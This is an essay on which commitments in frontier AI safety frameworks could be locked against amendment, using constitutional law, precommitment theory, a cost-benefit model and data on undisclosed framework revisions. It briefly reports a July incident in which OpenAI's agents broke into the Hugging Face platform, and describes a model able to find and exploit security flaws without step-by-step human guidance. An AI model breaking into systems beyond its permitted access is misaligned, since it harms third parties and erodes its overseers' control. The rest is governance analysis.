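# Which commitments in frontier AI safety frameworks could be made unamendable

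## What safety frameworks promise and what it means to make a promise unamendable

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds the most capable AI models explains how it will keep those models from causing a catastrophe. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They mostly address the risks that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research so much that people can't keep track of it. In each framework, the company makes promises about what it will do when its models are more dangerous than they are now.

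The company can also take those promises back, because it wrote the framework and can rewrite it. This raises a question familiar to constitutional lawyers from the study of states, which is whether some promises should be unamendable and, if so, which ones. Answering it takes some background on what a framework contains and how lawmakers have made rules unamendable elsewhere.

### The parts of a framework

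METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025, most of which have the same basic structure.

| Part | Content | Example | Frameworks with this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | The kinds of catastrophe the company watches for | Amazon: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | 12 of 12 |
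| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards | Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels" | 9 |
| Evaluations | Tests of whether a model has reached a threshold, and when to run them | Microsoft: a first check at least every six months | 9 (timing of tests) |
| Safeguards | Protection against theft of the model, and limits on what users can get it to do | Amazon: no public release unless safeguards are in place | 11 (theft), 12 (use) |
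| Consequences | What happens if the safeguards are not ready | Meta: stop development if it cannot mitigate a critical risk | 9 (halt release), 8 (halt development) |
| Governance | Who decides and who checks | Naver: the board or its risk committee has the last word | 12 |
| Update procedure | How the company changes the framework | Anthropic: the board approves changes | 12 |

The core of a safety framework has fewer parts than the table lists. According to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a framework defines thresholds, commits the developer to tests that show whether a model has crossed one, and specifies the consequence if it has. Together these form an if-then commitment (if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place), a term Zhu connects with the writer Holden Karnofsky.

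One of OpenAI's if-then commitments took effect in September 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability, including cybersecurity, and has an upper threshold called Critical. A model that reaches it needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *Path to Astra* announced that OpenAI's model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at this level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

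Some if-then commitments also include a conditional pause, a promise to delay training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. Anthropic's first policy had one. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

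### Who writes the frameworks, and who rewrites them

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined them later. By the end of 2025, twelve of these companies had done so: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver.

Most of this remains voluntary, though the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and publish the new text with a justification within thirty days of any material change. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories send each update to the EU's AI Office. Zhu points out that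 both regimes accept a snapshot of the revised document. The law requires a company to have a framework on certain topics and to follow it, but the company still largely chooses how much to promise.

Companies revise their frameworks often. Zhu counts nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of xAI's and four of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic issued five of its versions between February and July 2026. Companies have a good reason to revise, which is that they expect to learn more about the risks. OpenAI (2023) introduced its first framework as "a living document", and Anthropic uses the same phrase today. But in the revisions that Zhu traced commitment by commitment, 75% of the changes weakened or removed something. That figure is somewhat inflated because Zhu counts a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect. It is still a good reason to ask whether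 any of these commitments should be made unamendable.

The timing of an amendment also matters. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after Astra had come near the Critical threshold. (The breach was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models.) Two weeks later, OpenAI declared that the threshold had been met. The rewrite may well improve the framework, but the company that owed the safeguards was rewriting the terms just as they began to apply.

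### Degrees of entrenchment

Lawyers call a rule entrenched when it is harder to change than ordinary rules. Entrenchment comes in degrees, and German law includes the full range. The Bundestag, the elected chamber of parliament, passes most statutes by a simple majority of the votes cast. Amending the constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, requires two thirds of the Bundestag's members and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the state governments sit. A few things in the Basic Law cannot be amended by any majority in either chamber.

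Rules in the middle of the scale can require, for example, a larger majority, a waiting period, a second vote after an election, or the consent of an outside body. A company can adopt most of these requirements. A framework that executives can change by themselves is at the bottom of the scale, and one that they can change only with the board's approval is a little higher.

The unamendable clause, at the top, is a rule that the usual officeholders may not alter or remove through the ordinary amendment procedure. Such a clause need not be permanent. German lawyers call the one in their Basic Law an eternity clause, but Article 146 of the same law leaves the German people free to replace the whole constitution.

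Article 79(3) of the German constitution forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the principle that the states take part in making law, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Parliament can still change the wording as long as the principles survive, and the Federal Constitutional Court decides any dispute about whether they have.

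India also protects parts of its constitution from amendment, but without listing them. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the Supreme Court ruled by seven to six that Parliament cannot use its amending power to destroy the constitution's "basic structure", a phrase that does not appear in the text. The judges in the majority did not agree on one list of what the structure includes, and later judges have filled it in case by case, adding for instance judicial review and the secular character of the state.

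A written list gives everyone fair warning, but its drafters may leave out something that turns out to matter. Judges who look for a protected core can deal with an abuse that nobody foresaw, though nobody knows where the core ends until they rule. Companies have less choice between these methods than states do, because any company can write a list into its policy, but a basic-structure doctrine needs judges whom the company cannot overrule.

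### The two-step problem

Suppose rule 5 of a framework requires the developer to publish every revision with the changes marked, and rule 6 forbids anyone to amend or remove rule 5. Nothing protects rule 6 itself, so the board can follow the amendment procedure to repeal rule 6 at one meeting, then amend or remove rule 5 at the next.

Real constitutions have this gap. Article V of the United States Constitution guarantees that no state will lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but the guarantee does not cover itself, and scholars have long argued over whether two amendments in a row could get around it. Germany's Article 79(3) does not name itself among the things it protects either, though most German scholars treat the protection as implied. In Portugal the gap mattered in practice. The 1976 constitution listed matters that no revision could touch, including collective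 ownership of the main means of production. In 1989 parliament rewrote that item, which now protects the coexistence of public, private and cooperative ownership.

Any drafter of a lock should repair this by writing that nobody may amend or remove rule 5 *or rule 6*. Those words will not hold by themselves, though, as a later episode in India shows. In 1976 Parliament took the first of the two steps by amending the article on amendments to declare that its power had no limits and that no court could question the result. The Supreme Court, a body outside Parliament, struck those provisions down in *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980).

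### Why anyone would bind a later self

The usual explanation for why someone might want to restrict their own future choices comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens but knows that their song will make him steer for the rocks. So he stops his sailors' ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them beforehand to ignore him when he begs for release. He foresees when and how his judgement will fail and acts while it is still sound, which Elster calls precommitment.

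A developer can foresee a similar temptation. If a model crosses a threshold before the safeguards are ready, that will probably happen when a release would earn a great deal of money and a rival is close behind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that work on its safety goals can clash with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and says it will "strive" not to lower a goal merely because it has failed to reach it. This is a weak form of precommitment, because Anthropic remains free to make such revisions.

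Others can also rely more on a commitment if the company that made it cannot revoke it a few months later. They include engineers choosing an employer, governments deciding how much to legislate, and competitors deciding whether to hold back.

Elster later came to doubt that the story applied to constitutions. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he conceded that people who write constitutions often want to bind others, and only seldom themselves. That may describe companies more accurately too, since founders who want to lock a safety commitment could be worrying less about their own weakness than about the directors and shareholders who will come after them.

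Unlike Ulysses, AI developers do not know exactly what is coming. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for governments, which may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. A company faces the same dilemma with its own rules. If it makes the wrong rule unamendable, it may have to keep following it through several generations of models.

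### Where a company differs from a state

In the German and Indian constitutional cases, courts separate from the amending parliament could declare its amendments void. A developer has no such court of its own. At Anthropic, a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the judgement calls about what the policy means and also proposes changes to it together with the chief executive. Outside courts can intervene only where a statute, a contract or the company's own charter gives them something to enforce.

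A developer that keeps to a strict framework can lose customers, staff and its place at the frontier to rivals with laxer ones, a risk that a parliament bound by a constitution does not usually face. Until February 2026 Anthropic had a public commitment, restated in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. It dropped the commitment, arguing that if one careful company pauses while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Whether or not that argument is right, it applies far more strongly to a promise to stop training than to a promise to publish a document.

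A clause that forbids amendment achieves little if the company may withdraw the document that contains it. Replacing the German constitution takes a free decision of the German people, but a company can replace its own voluntary policy by itself. Statutes such as California's limit this freedom only in part, because a developer can meet its legal duties in one document and keep its further promises in another. OpenAI (2026) did this in May, when it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European requirements and left the practices that go beyond the law in its older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic likewise deals with additional legal requirements outside its RSP. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's newest safety measures as "voluntary and unilateral" and said he hoped to formalize them over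 time.

### Whether any framework has such a clause today

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* contains no sign that any framework limits its own revision. All twelve frameworks it compares have an update policy, which METR describes as an intention to revise periodically, with a protocol for doing so. A limit on revision is not among the nine elements it lists. This is weak evidence that no such limit exists, since a survey of common features could easily miss a clause that only one company had adopted.

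Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since July 2026, has no unamendable clause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose all changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the board.

The commitment in Anthropic's policy that comes closest to being unamendable is in a table of planned safeguards, in the row on models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic writes that the specifics may change but that it "will maintain equally or more robust measures over time". This is a non-regression clause, a rule that lets a company replace its measures only with others that are at least as protective. The clause restricts what Anthropic may do while the policy stands as written, but it doesn't restrict changes to the policy itself,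 so the board could delete it by the same procedure as any other sentence.

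## How to decide whether a commitment can be locked

Anthropic's non-regression clause on chemical and biological weapons requires the level of protection to be maintained but allows the particular safeguards to change. Someone choosing which commitments to lock can begin by making the same distinction throughout a framework, then examine what remains after setting aside the safeguards that may change.

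### Separating the rule from its parameters

Most commitments combine a rule with parameters, which are details such as numbers, dates, named tests and named safeguards. Suppose a framework says the developer will run a particular set of biology tests on its most capable model every six months and publish the results within thirty days. The rule is that the developer regularly tests its most capable model for dangerous knowledge of biology and publishes the results. The parameters are the choice of tests, the six months and the thirty days.

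Parameters become outdated, and a precise number in a locked clause stays that way because it leaves little room for interpretation. *Tiered Constitutional Design* (Dixon and Landau, 2018) examines constitutions that make some provisions harder to amend than others. One of its examples is the American right to a jury in civil cases worth more than twenty dollars. Twenty dollars was worth far more in 1791 than it is now, but nearly all constitutional scholars still think it would be wrong, or at least very doubtful, for judges to read the figure as a larger one. Tests of AI models can become outdated within a year or two, once every new model gets nearly full marks.

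A drafter can tell whether a detail is a parameter or part of the rule by replacing it with another plausible value and checking whether the commitment still serves its purpose. Testing every five months instead of six changes little, so the interval is a parameter. The words "before release" also concern timing, but they are part of the rule because a test run after release cannot stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

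Leaving parameters open is also risky, because a company could keep the rule about regular testing but stretch the interval to ten years. To prevent this, the drafter can set an outer limit or allow changes in only one direction, as a non-regression clause does. But one-way clauses can make mistakes hard to undo. Ecuador's 2008 constitution requires a specially elected assembly for any amendment that restricts rights. In 2014, as Dixon and Landau recount, the Constitutional Court let the legislature remove presidential term limits by the easiest procedure, partly on the ground that this expanded the rights of voters and candidates. When a new president wanted to restore the limits in 2017, the court seemed likely to require an assembly, since restoring them would now restrict those rights. The president avoided this by calling a referendum before the court could rule.

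### Five questions to ask about the rule

Once the parameters are out of the way, the drafter can put five questions to the rule.

1. Does its value depend on facts about AI that may change?
2. Does its value depend on what rival developers do?
3. Can the company always keep it?
4. Can an outsider see a breach?
5. Can the company empty the rule without amending it?

A commitment is a better candidate for locking if it would stay useful as the facts about AI change. A rule that identifies dangerous models by the computing power used to train them stops serving its purpose if much smaller models become just as capable, but a rule requiring the company to announce changes to its framework is useful on almost any view of how AI will develop. One way to check a rule is to ask whether people who disagree about the risks would all want it. The essay *Justification by constitution and tiered constitutional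 design?* (2024) uses a similar standard for states. It favours firm entrenchment for a "democratic minimum core", about which citizens have far less room for reasonable disagreement than about the rest of a constitution.

The value of a commitment can depend on what competitors do. A promise to hold back a model protects the public less, and puts the company at a greater disadvantage, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later. Competitors' actions make little difference to the value of a promise that the board will vote on every change to the framework.

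*Ability to keep the commitment.* Companies control their own conduct much better than results. A company can always hold a vote, publish a document or ask an outside body for its opinion. It may be unable to keep the risk of theft below a stated level, because that depends on who is trying to break in and how skilled they are. If it locks a commitment it later cannot keep, it has to break the commitment or pretend to have kept it.

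Locking a commitment is useful only if someone outside the company can tell when the company has broken it. Vague wording makes this difficult. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the company's 2026 policy, conceded that the early versions had "huge decision-critical ambiguities", in an exchange reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Dixon and Landau expect clear rules to be easier to enforce politically, because an opposition can more easily rally people against a president who overstays a one-term limit than against one who violates "the separation of powers".

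A locked commitment can be emptied without being amended. A government can silence its critics without touching the free-speech clause by putting its own people in charge of the media regulator, weakening the courts and then suing its opponents for defamation. A lock can also fail through interpretation. From 1982, Honduras forbade any amendment of its one-term limit for presidents, but the country's Supreme Court removed the limit in 2015. A developer could empty a locked promise to test "frontier models" by deciding that its newest model is not a frontier model.

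It is hard to make a rule both clear and impossible to evade, because the more precisely a clause says what it forbids, the easier it is to find something equivalent that it doesn't forbid. Dixon and Landau therefore recommend combining a few precise prohibitions with a broad standard that covers their purpose. In a company without its own court, the staff would usually have to apply the broad standard to themselves.

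A bad answer to one of the questions is often a reason to redraft the commitment. The drafter can turn a promise about results into a promise about conduct, or require the company to publish the facts that would reveal a breach. Sometimes the redrafted commitment is too weak to matter, and then it is better to keep the original and leave it open to amendment.

### Weighing the benefit of a lock against its cost

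Few rules will get five perfect answers, so the drafter also needs a way to trade one weakness against another. A simple model has five quantities, all for the period the lock is meant to last:

- *a* is the chance that the company would otherwise revise the rule to suit itself;
- *L* is the harm such a revision would do;
- *e* is the chance that the company evades the lock;
- *b* is the chance that the rule turns out to be wrong;
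- *C* is the cost of being stuck with a wrong rule.

Without a lock, the expected harm is *aL*. A wrong rule costs little in this case, because the company can amend it. With a lock, a self-serving revision does harm only if the company also evades the lock, which gives *aeL*, but the company now bears the expected cost of a wrong rule, *bC*. The lock is worth having when *aL* is greater than *aeL* + *bC*, which rearranges to:

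*a*(1 − *e*)*L* > *bC*

Dividing the left side by *C* gives the break-even value of *b*, the highest chance of being wrong at which the lock is still worthwhile. The table applies the model to an easy case and a hard one. All the numbers are invented, and *L* and *C* are in arbitrary units of harm.

| | Easy case: publish every revision with the changes marked | Hard case: stop training if the safeguards are not ready, whatever rivals do |
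|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| *L* | 20 | 100 |
| *e* | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| *b* | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| *C* | 5 | 150 |
| Benefit, *a*(1 − *e*)*L* | 4.8 | 18 |
| Cost, *bC* | 0.25 | 60 |
| Break-even *b* | 0.96 | 0.12 |

In the easy case, locking the rule is worthwhile unless the rule is more than 96% likely to turn out wrong. Two people who put that chance at 5% and 50% could still agree to lock it. In the hard case, locking the rule is worthwhile only if the chance is below 12%, and the drafter has put it at 40%.

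The promise in the hard case matters more, since a self-serving revision is twice as likely and does five times the harm, but it is still the worse candidate for a lock. Strengthening the lock doesn't help much. Even if nobody could evade it, the benefit would rise only to 60, which equals the lock's expected harm. Reducing *C* helps more. Suppose the drafter adds an exit that opens only when an outside body confirms that the rule has become harmful, and that this cuts *C* to 30 but gives the company another way to cheat, raising *e* to 0.75. The benefit is then 15 and the expected harm 12, so the lock is barely worth adding.

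The five questions help to estimate these quantities. Changing facts and the behaviour of rivals mostly affect *b*, a rule that the company may be unable to keep has a high *C*, and hidden breaches and easy ways of making the rule meaningless raise *e*. Nobody has good data on any of the five quantities. Zhu found that 75% of the changes traced in published frameworks weakened or removed something. This figure is relevant to *a* but is not an estimate of it, because a company can weaken a rule for honest reasons. The model also treats evasion as purely bad, but evasion can let a company escape a harmful rule, so *C* should be somewhat lower for a lock that is easy to evade.

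### Why a floor often works better than a fixed rule

Economists have studied the same trade-off in retirement saving. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) models a saver who decides today how much freedom to leave to a later self. The later self will know more, for example about an expensive illness, but will also be tempted to overspend. A saver who expects no temptation should keep every option open, while one who expects no new information should fix the whole plan in advance. Most people expect both temptation and new information, so the best choice for them lies between these extremes.

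In the model, the saver divides a sum between spending now, *c*, and savings, *k*. The planning self wants to maximise *θU*(*c*) + *W*(*k*). Here *U* and *W* measure the value of spending and of savings, and *θ* is how urgent the need for money turns out to be. The later self gives savings less weight and maximises *θU*(*c*) + *βW*(*k*), where *β* is less than one. Only the later self observes *θ*.

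A tempted self with need *θ* makes the same choice as an untempted self with need *θ*/*β*. If temptation halves the weight on savings, so that *β* is 0.5, a tempted person whose real need is 1 will spend like an untempted person whose need is 2. If real needs never go above 1.5, none could justify that much spending, so the planning self loses nothing by ruling it out in advance.

This is why the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. Amador and colleagues conclude that this minimum is the only restriction needed, leaving the saver free to save more, if the distribution of needs meets a condition that many common distributions satisfy. The stronger the temptation, the higher the minimum should be. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov (2013) corrected two of the paper's results. They showed that the best arrangement can also include "money-burning",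 a penalty that destroys some of the saver's money, in cases where the original paper had ruled this out.

For an AI developer, commercial pressure corresponds to the saver's temptation, and what the company learns about its models corresponds to the saver's needs. By analogy, the company should lock out the choices that no plausible discovery could justify and keep its freedom over the rest. Evidence that a particular safeguard doesn't work would justify dropping it, but it is hard to think of a discovery about AI that would justify concealing that the framework had changed.

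The analogy also covers founders who want to bind future directors, because Amador and colleagues apply the same mathematics to a constitution that limits government spending. In that case, citizens restrain rulers who want to spend more than the citizens do. The analogy is weaker on measurement, because savings can be measured on a single scale and safety measures often cannot. It is easy to define a floor for how often a company runs its tests, but much harder to define one for how safe a model is.

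The trade-off between commitment and flexibility also depends on the later self being the only one who can observe the need. If an outside party could verify the need, the saver could have both by signing a contract that allowed extra spending only in a real emergency. The exit in the hard case above relies on this kind of outside verification. An escape clause is much safer if someone other than the developer decides whether its condition has been met.

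### Why a framework should have few locks

The model in the table covers one commitment at a time, but locks affect one another. Dixon and Landau argue for a tiered constitution, in which most provisions are fairly easy to amend and a small core is difficult or impossible to amend. They reject making every provision moderately difficult to amend, because that threshold may be too high for routine corrections and still too low to stop a determined majority from dismantling the courts.

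Dixon and Landau also warn against putting too much in the top tier, because the whole constitution then becomes rigid and its users start looking for ways to escape it. They cite work by the political scientist Donald Lutz on thirty national constitutions, which found that countries were more likely to replace a constitution if it was very easy or very hard to amend. Each additional lock likewise gives a developer another reason to replace its whole framework, and the replacement could remove the good locks along with the bad ones. In the model, adding a doubtful lock raises *e* for all the others.

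### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky has made the most developed argument against locking much. He worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, and led the policy rewrite that removed the company's commitment to pause.

Karnofsky thinks any rigid commitment will make the wrong thing harder to do later if the people who wrote it foresaw the future well, and the right thing harder if they didn't. The less sure they are that they can write a commitment that will be good in almost any circumstances, the less they should bind themselves. He came to believe that writing one is harder than he had thought when he first promoted such policies.

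Being bound to a poor rule also does harm beyond the effort of following it. The work often falls to the employees who care most about safety, which takes them away from more useful projects. Staff who find a requirement unreasonable tend to follow its wording and ignore its purpose. Others come to resent safety rules in general. Karnofsky adds that a requirement with drastic consequences puts pressure on the people who judge whether a model has triggered it.

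Karnofsky therefore wants goals that are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, which means good for safety under many different assumptions. His example of a success is Anthropic's work to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The goal was demanding but achievable, and because the policy named it publicly, many departments with other priorities cooperated. His example of a mixed result is security. The policy led the company to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He worries that this drew effort away from many smaller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

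Karnofsky thinks it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, and that people should judge each revision on its merits without presuming that loosening a commitment is a betrayal. He began pushing for the new policy in February 2025, and it took a year. He offers this as evidence that Anthropic could not revise its commitments whenever it liked.

Most of this argument is about whether the facts will change and whether the company can keep the rule. Where a rule does badly on those questions, *b* and *C* are high and Karnofsky is probably right to oppose a lock. But his examples are demanding technical goals, and the argument is much weaker against a simple duty to publish or to hold a vote. Such a duty is easy to keep, and its value doesn't depend on predicting which security measures will matter most.

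Karnofsky's standard for revisions is hard to apply. It requires a procedure that can tell good reasons for a change from bad ones, whereas an unamendable clause blocks both. At most developers, the people running that procedure would be executives or directors with a stake in the result. His ideal resembles the case of the saver whose emergencies an outsider can verify. Without such an outsider, a flat prohibition may be better for the few rules that the company will hardly ever have a good reason to change.

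### The reply that a revisable promise is no commitment

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of Karnofsky's critics, argued in the discussion Mowshowitz reproduces that people need to be able to rely on commitments when conditions are unfavourable, because keeping them is easy at other times. Oliver Habryka, another critic, objected to Anthropic's talk of finding out which firm commitments work best, on the grounds that a company trying out different commitments has not made a firm one. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic should say what it "intends" to do and stop using the word "committed".

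The critics also say that people relied on the old policy. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, Anthropic and its staff used it to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to stricter regulation. Thomas disputed parts of this but agreed that the policy played some role in recruitment, and that he and others at the company had made it sound more binding than it was. He also said that, from January 2025, staff had wide access to early discussions of a new approach. People outside the company who relied on the published text that year could not see those discussions, so the long internal debate that Karnofsky mentions gave them no warning, though it may have slowed the revision.

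These objections depend on whether outsiders can see a breach and whether the company can make the promise meaningless. Mowshowitz points out that public anger enforced the old policy, since no court or regulator did. People can be angry about a breach only if the company made a promise definite enough to break. If the company can answer every complaint by saying that the text was always open to revision, then *e* is close to one and the promise protects very little.

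The reply does not show that Anthropic should have locked its old commitments. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company held to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody wants the company to make a pause that makes no sense purely because it promised to. The two sides are closer on whether those particular rules should have been permanent than the tone of the dispute suggests.

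Karnofsky and Ó hÉigeartaigh disagree most about rivals. Karnofsky sees competitors who would carry on regardless as a reason not to make certain promises, above all a promise to pause alone. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks a commitment is supposed to withstand that sort of pressure. Both can be right about different promises, because pressure from rivals sometimes only makes a promise harder to keep and sometimes removes most of its benefit. Mowshowitz adds that a company whose promise depends on what others do should say so. A drafter who expects to give way when rivals press ahead should write that condition into the rule before deciding whether to lock it.

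## Locking the disclosure of revisions

A useful duty to disclose revisions would require the company to publish every new version of its framework, date it, identify what has changed, and keep the old versions where anyone can read them. Readers need the dates to tell which promises applied when a particular model came out, and the old versions to check what the company says about its changes.

Some developers already do much of this. Anthropic promises in its policy to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, record changes in a changelog, and keep the current version on its website. It doesn't promise to keep old versions of the policy there, though it does promise to keep old copies of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a companion document that lists its safety goals. Anthropic (2026) links to earlier versions of the policy back to 2023, but a future board could remove those links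 without breaking any commitment.

### How much change goes unannounced

The best evidence on whether companies disclose their revisions comes from Zhu, who collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and whatever each company had published about its changes. Seven companies had issued at least two labelled versions. For twelve pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu traced each commitment from the old text to the new, which produced 710 entries.

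Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what consequence follows. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, and rewording a sentence at the same strength is not. For each material change, Zhu asked what a reader would learn from the company's own account of the revision and nothing else. There are three possible answers:

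- *announced*: the reader would know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction;
- *partially announced*: the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change;
- *silent*: the account doesn't identify the change at all.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the account. If a revision makes *M* material changes, of which *P* are partially announced and *S* are silent, then

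strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*  and  lenient rate = *S* / *M*.

Suppose a company changes ten commitments. Its changelog describes four of the changes properly, covers three more only with the phrase "updated security requirements", and omits the other three. The strict rate of undisclosed changes is 60%, because it includes the three vaguely described changes, and the lenient rate is 30%.

Those invented figures are close to the real ones. Companies published some kind of account for eight of the twelve pairs (xAI published none for its four), and those eight pairs contained 392 material changes. Companies announced 140 of the changes, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate is therefore 64% (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%), and the lenient rate is 30% (26% to 35%). Strict rates for single revisions ranged from 48% at Google DeepMind to 86% at Microsoft.

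The rates depend partly on how finely a coder divides the text. A coder who splits one commitment into three may count three silent changes where another would count one. When Zhu counted changed sections instead of changed commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Excluding new commitments and counting moves to other documents as weakenings, 75% of changes weakened or removed something. These changes were also harder to spot. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap appeared in seven of the eight pairs, although several pairs had only a handful of strengthenings. On the lenient measure it almost disappears, at 33% against 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention a weakening as a strengthening, but when they mentioned a weakening, they more often failed to make clear that the commitment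 had become weaker.

Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster found that specialists each see their own part of an organisation's work and nobody sees the whole. If so, the people who write a changelog would record the themes they had in mind and miss details, omitting both strengthenings and weakenings. Other sociologists have argued that organisations show outsiders a tidy formal structure and say little about whatever doesn't fit it, which would hide weakenings in particular. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits the data better but draws no conclusion about intent, since the writers may just be keener on the measures they have added. A drafter doesn't have to settle this, because a duty to list every change would cover omissions whether or not they were deliberate.

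### What a redline adds

Itemised changelogs had a strict rate of 61% and announcements in ordinary prose had one of 70%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhu had expected the changelogs to do much better. Longer accounts were hardly more informative than short ones. The number of items in an account correlated more strongly with the rate (rank correlation −0.58) than its length in words did (−0.24), though eight pairs are too few to measure either correlation well.

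A redline is a copy of the new text that marks every change from the old. Anthropic is the only developer in the study that publishes redlines, and it has done so for five revisions. Zhu gives redlined revisions a silent rate of zero by definition, then tests this on the April 2026 revision of Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to 3.1. Five of the 61 commitments had changed materially, and the redline showed all five changes. Anthropic's two prose summaries of the revision omitted one of the five and mentioned another without giving its direction.

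Anthropic described that revision as mostly clarification, with no significant substantive change. Zhu classified four of the five changes as weakenings. These may have been small, but a disclosure rule that covers only the changes a company considers significant would depend on the company's opinion of its own revision.

Redlines mark changes without explaining their effect. This one marked 15 passages, six of them editorial, and for two of the material changes, Anthropic published nothing that explained whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

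Anthropic's voluntary practice of publishing redlines also lapsed for version 3.0, its largest revision, in which Zhu counts 86 material changes.

### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after spot-checking 45. This was followed by three repeat runs, a blind recoding of 249 disputed entries, and a second coding of 50 entries by two other Claude models. All of these coders used Zhu's codebook, so their agreement shows that models can apply it consistently, but not that people would classify the changes the same way. Anthropic, one of the companies studied, makes all the models used for the coding.

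Agreement between Zhu and the two models that recoded the fifty entries was good on whether a change was material and weaker on whether the company had announced it. The standard measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On announcements, the models scored 0.59 and 0.60 against Zhu, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was "announced" or "partially announced". On these fifty entries, the models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, and Zhu's was 58%.

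The lenient rate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, largely because Zhu moved many changes from "silent" to "partially announced". The strict rate, which counts both groups, fell only from 67% to 64%. Zhu also has no comparison with other industries, so it is unknown whether 64% is unusually high.

The case for a lock holds even at the lowest of Zhu's estimates. If companies made no mention of 20% of the sections they changed, readers would be unaware of a good deal of what had changed.

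### What the law already requires

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires developers that materially modify their frameworks to publish the revised version and a justification within 30 days. The section doesn't define a material modification or require developers to keep the old text online. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. That ban might cover a justification that misdescribed a change.

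New York has adopted the same duty, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies to record more detail but publish less of it. For any update, material or not, a company that has signed the code must write a changelog describing how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and a date. It must give the EU's AI Office the unredacted update within five business days of approving it. It has to publish only a summary, and only so far as that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that signatories may withdraw from the code at any time.

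| | Deadline | Account of the changes | Old versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30 days after a material modification | A justification | No duty to keep them public |
| *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* | Five business days after approval, to the AI Office | A changelog of how and why | No duty to keep them public |
| Anthropic's policy | The day the revision takes effect | A record of the differences in a changelog | A promise to keep only the current version online |

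### Why a justification is not an enumeration

A justification explains why a company changed its framework, but even a sincere and detailed one can leave readers unable to tell which commitments still stand. An enumeration lists each commitment that changed and whether it became stronger or weaker.

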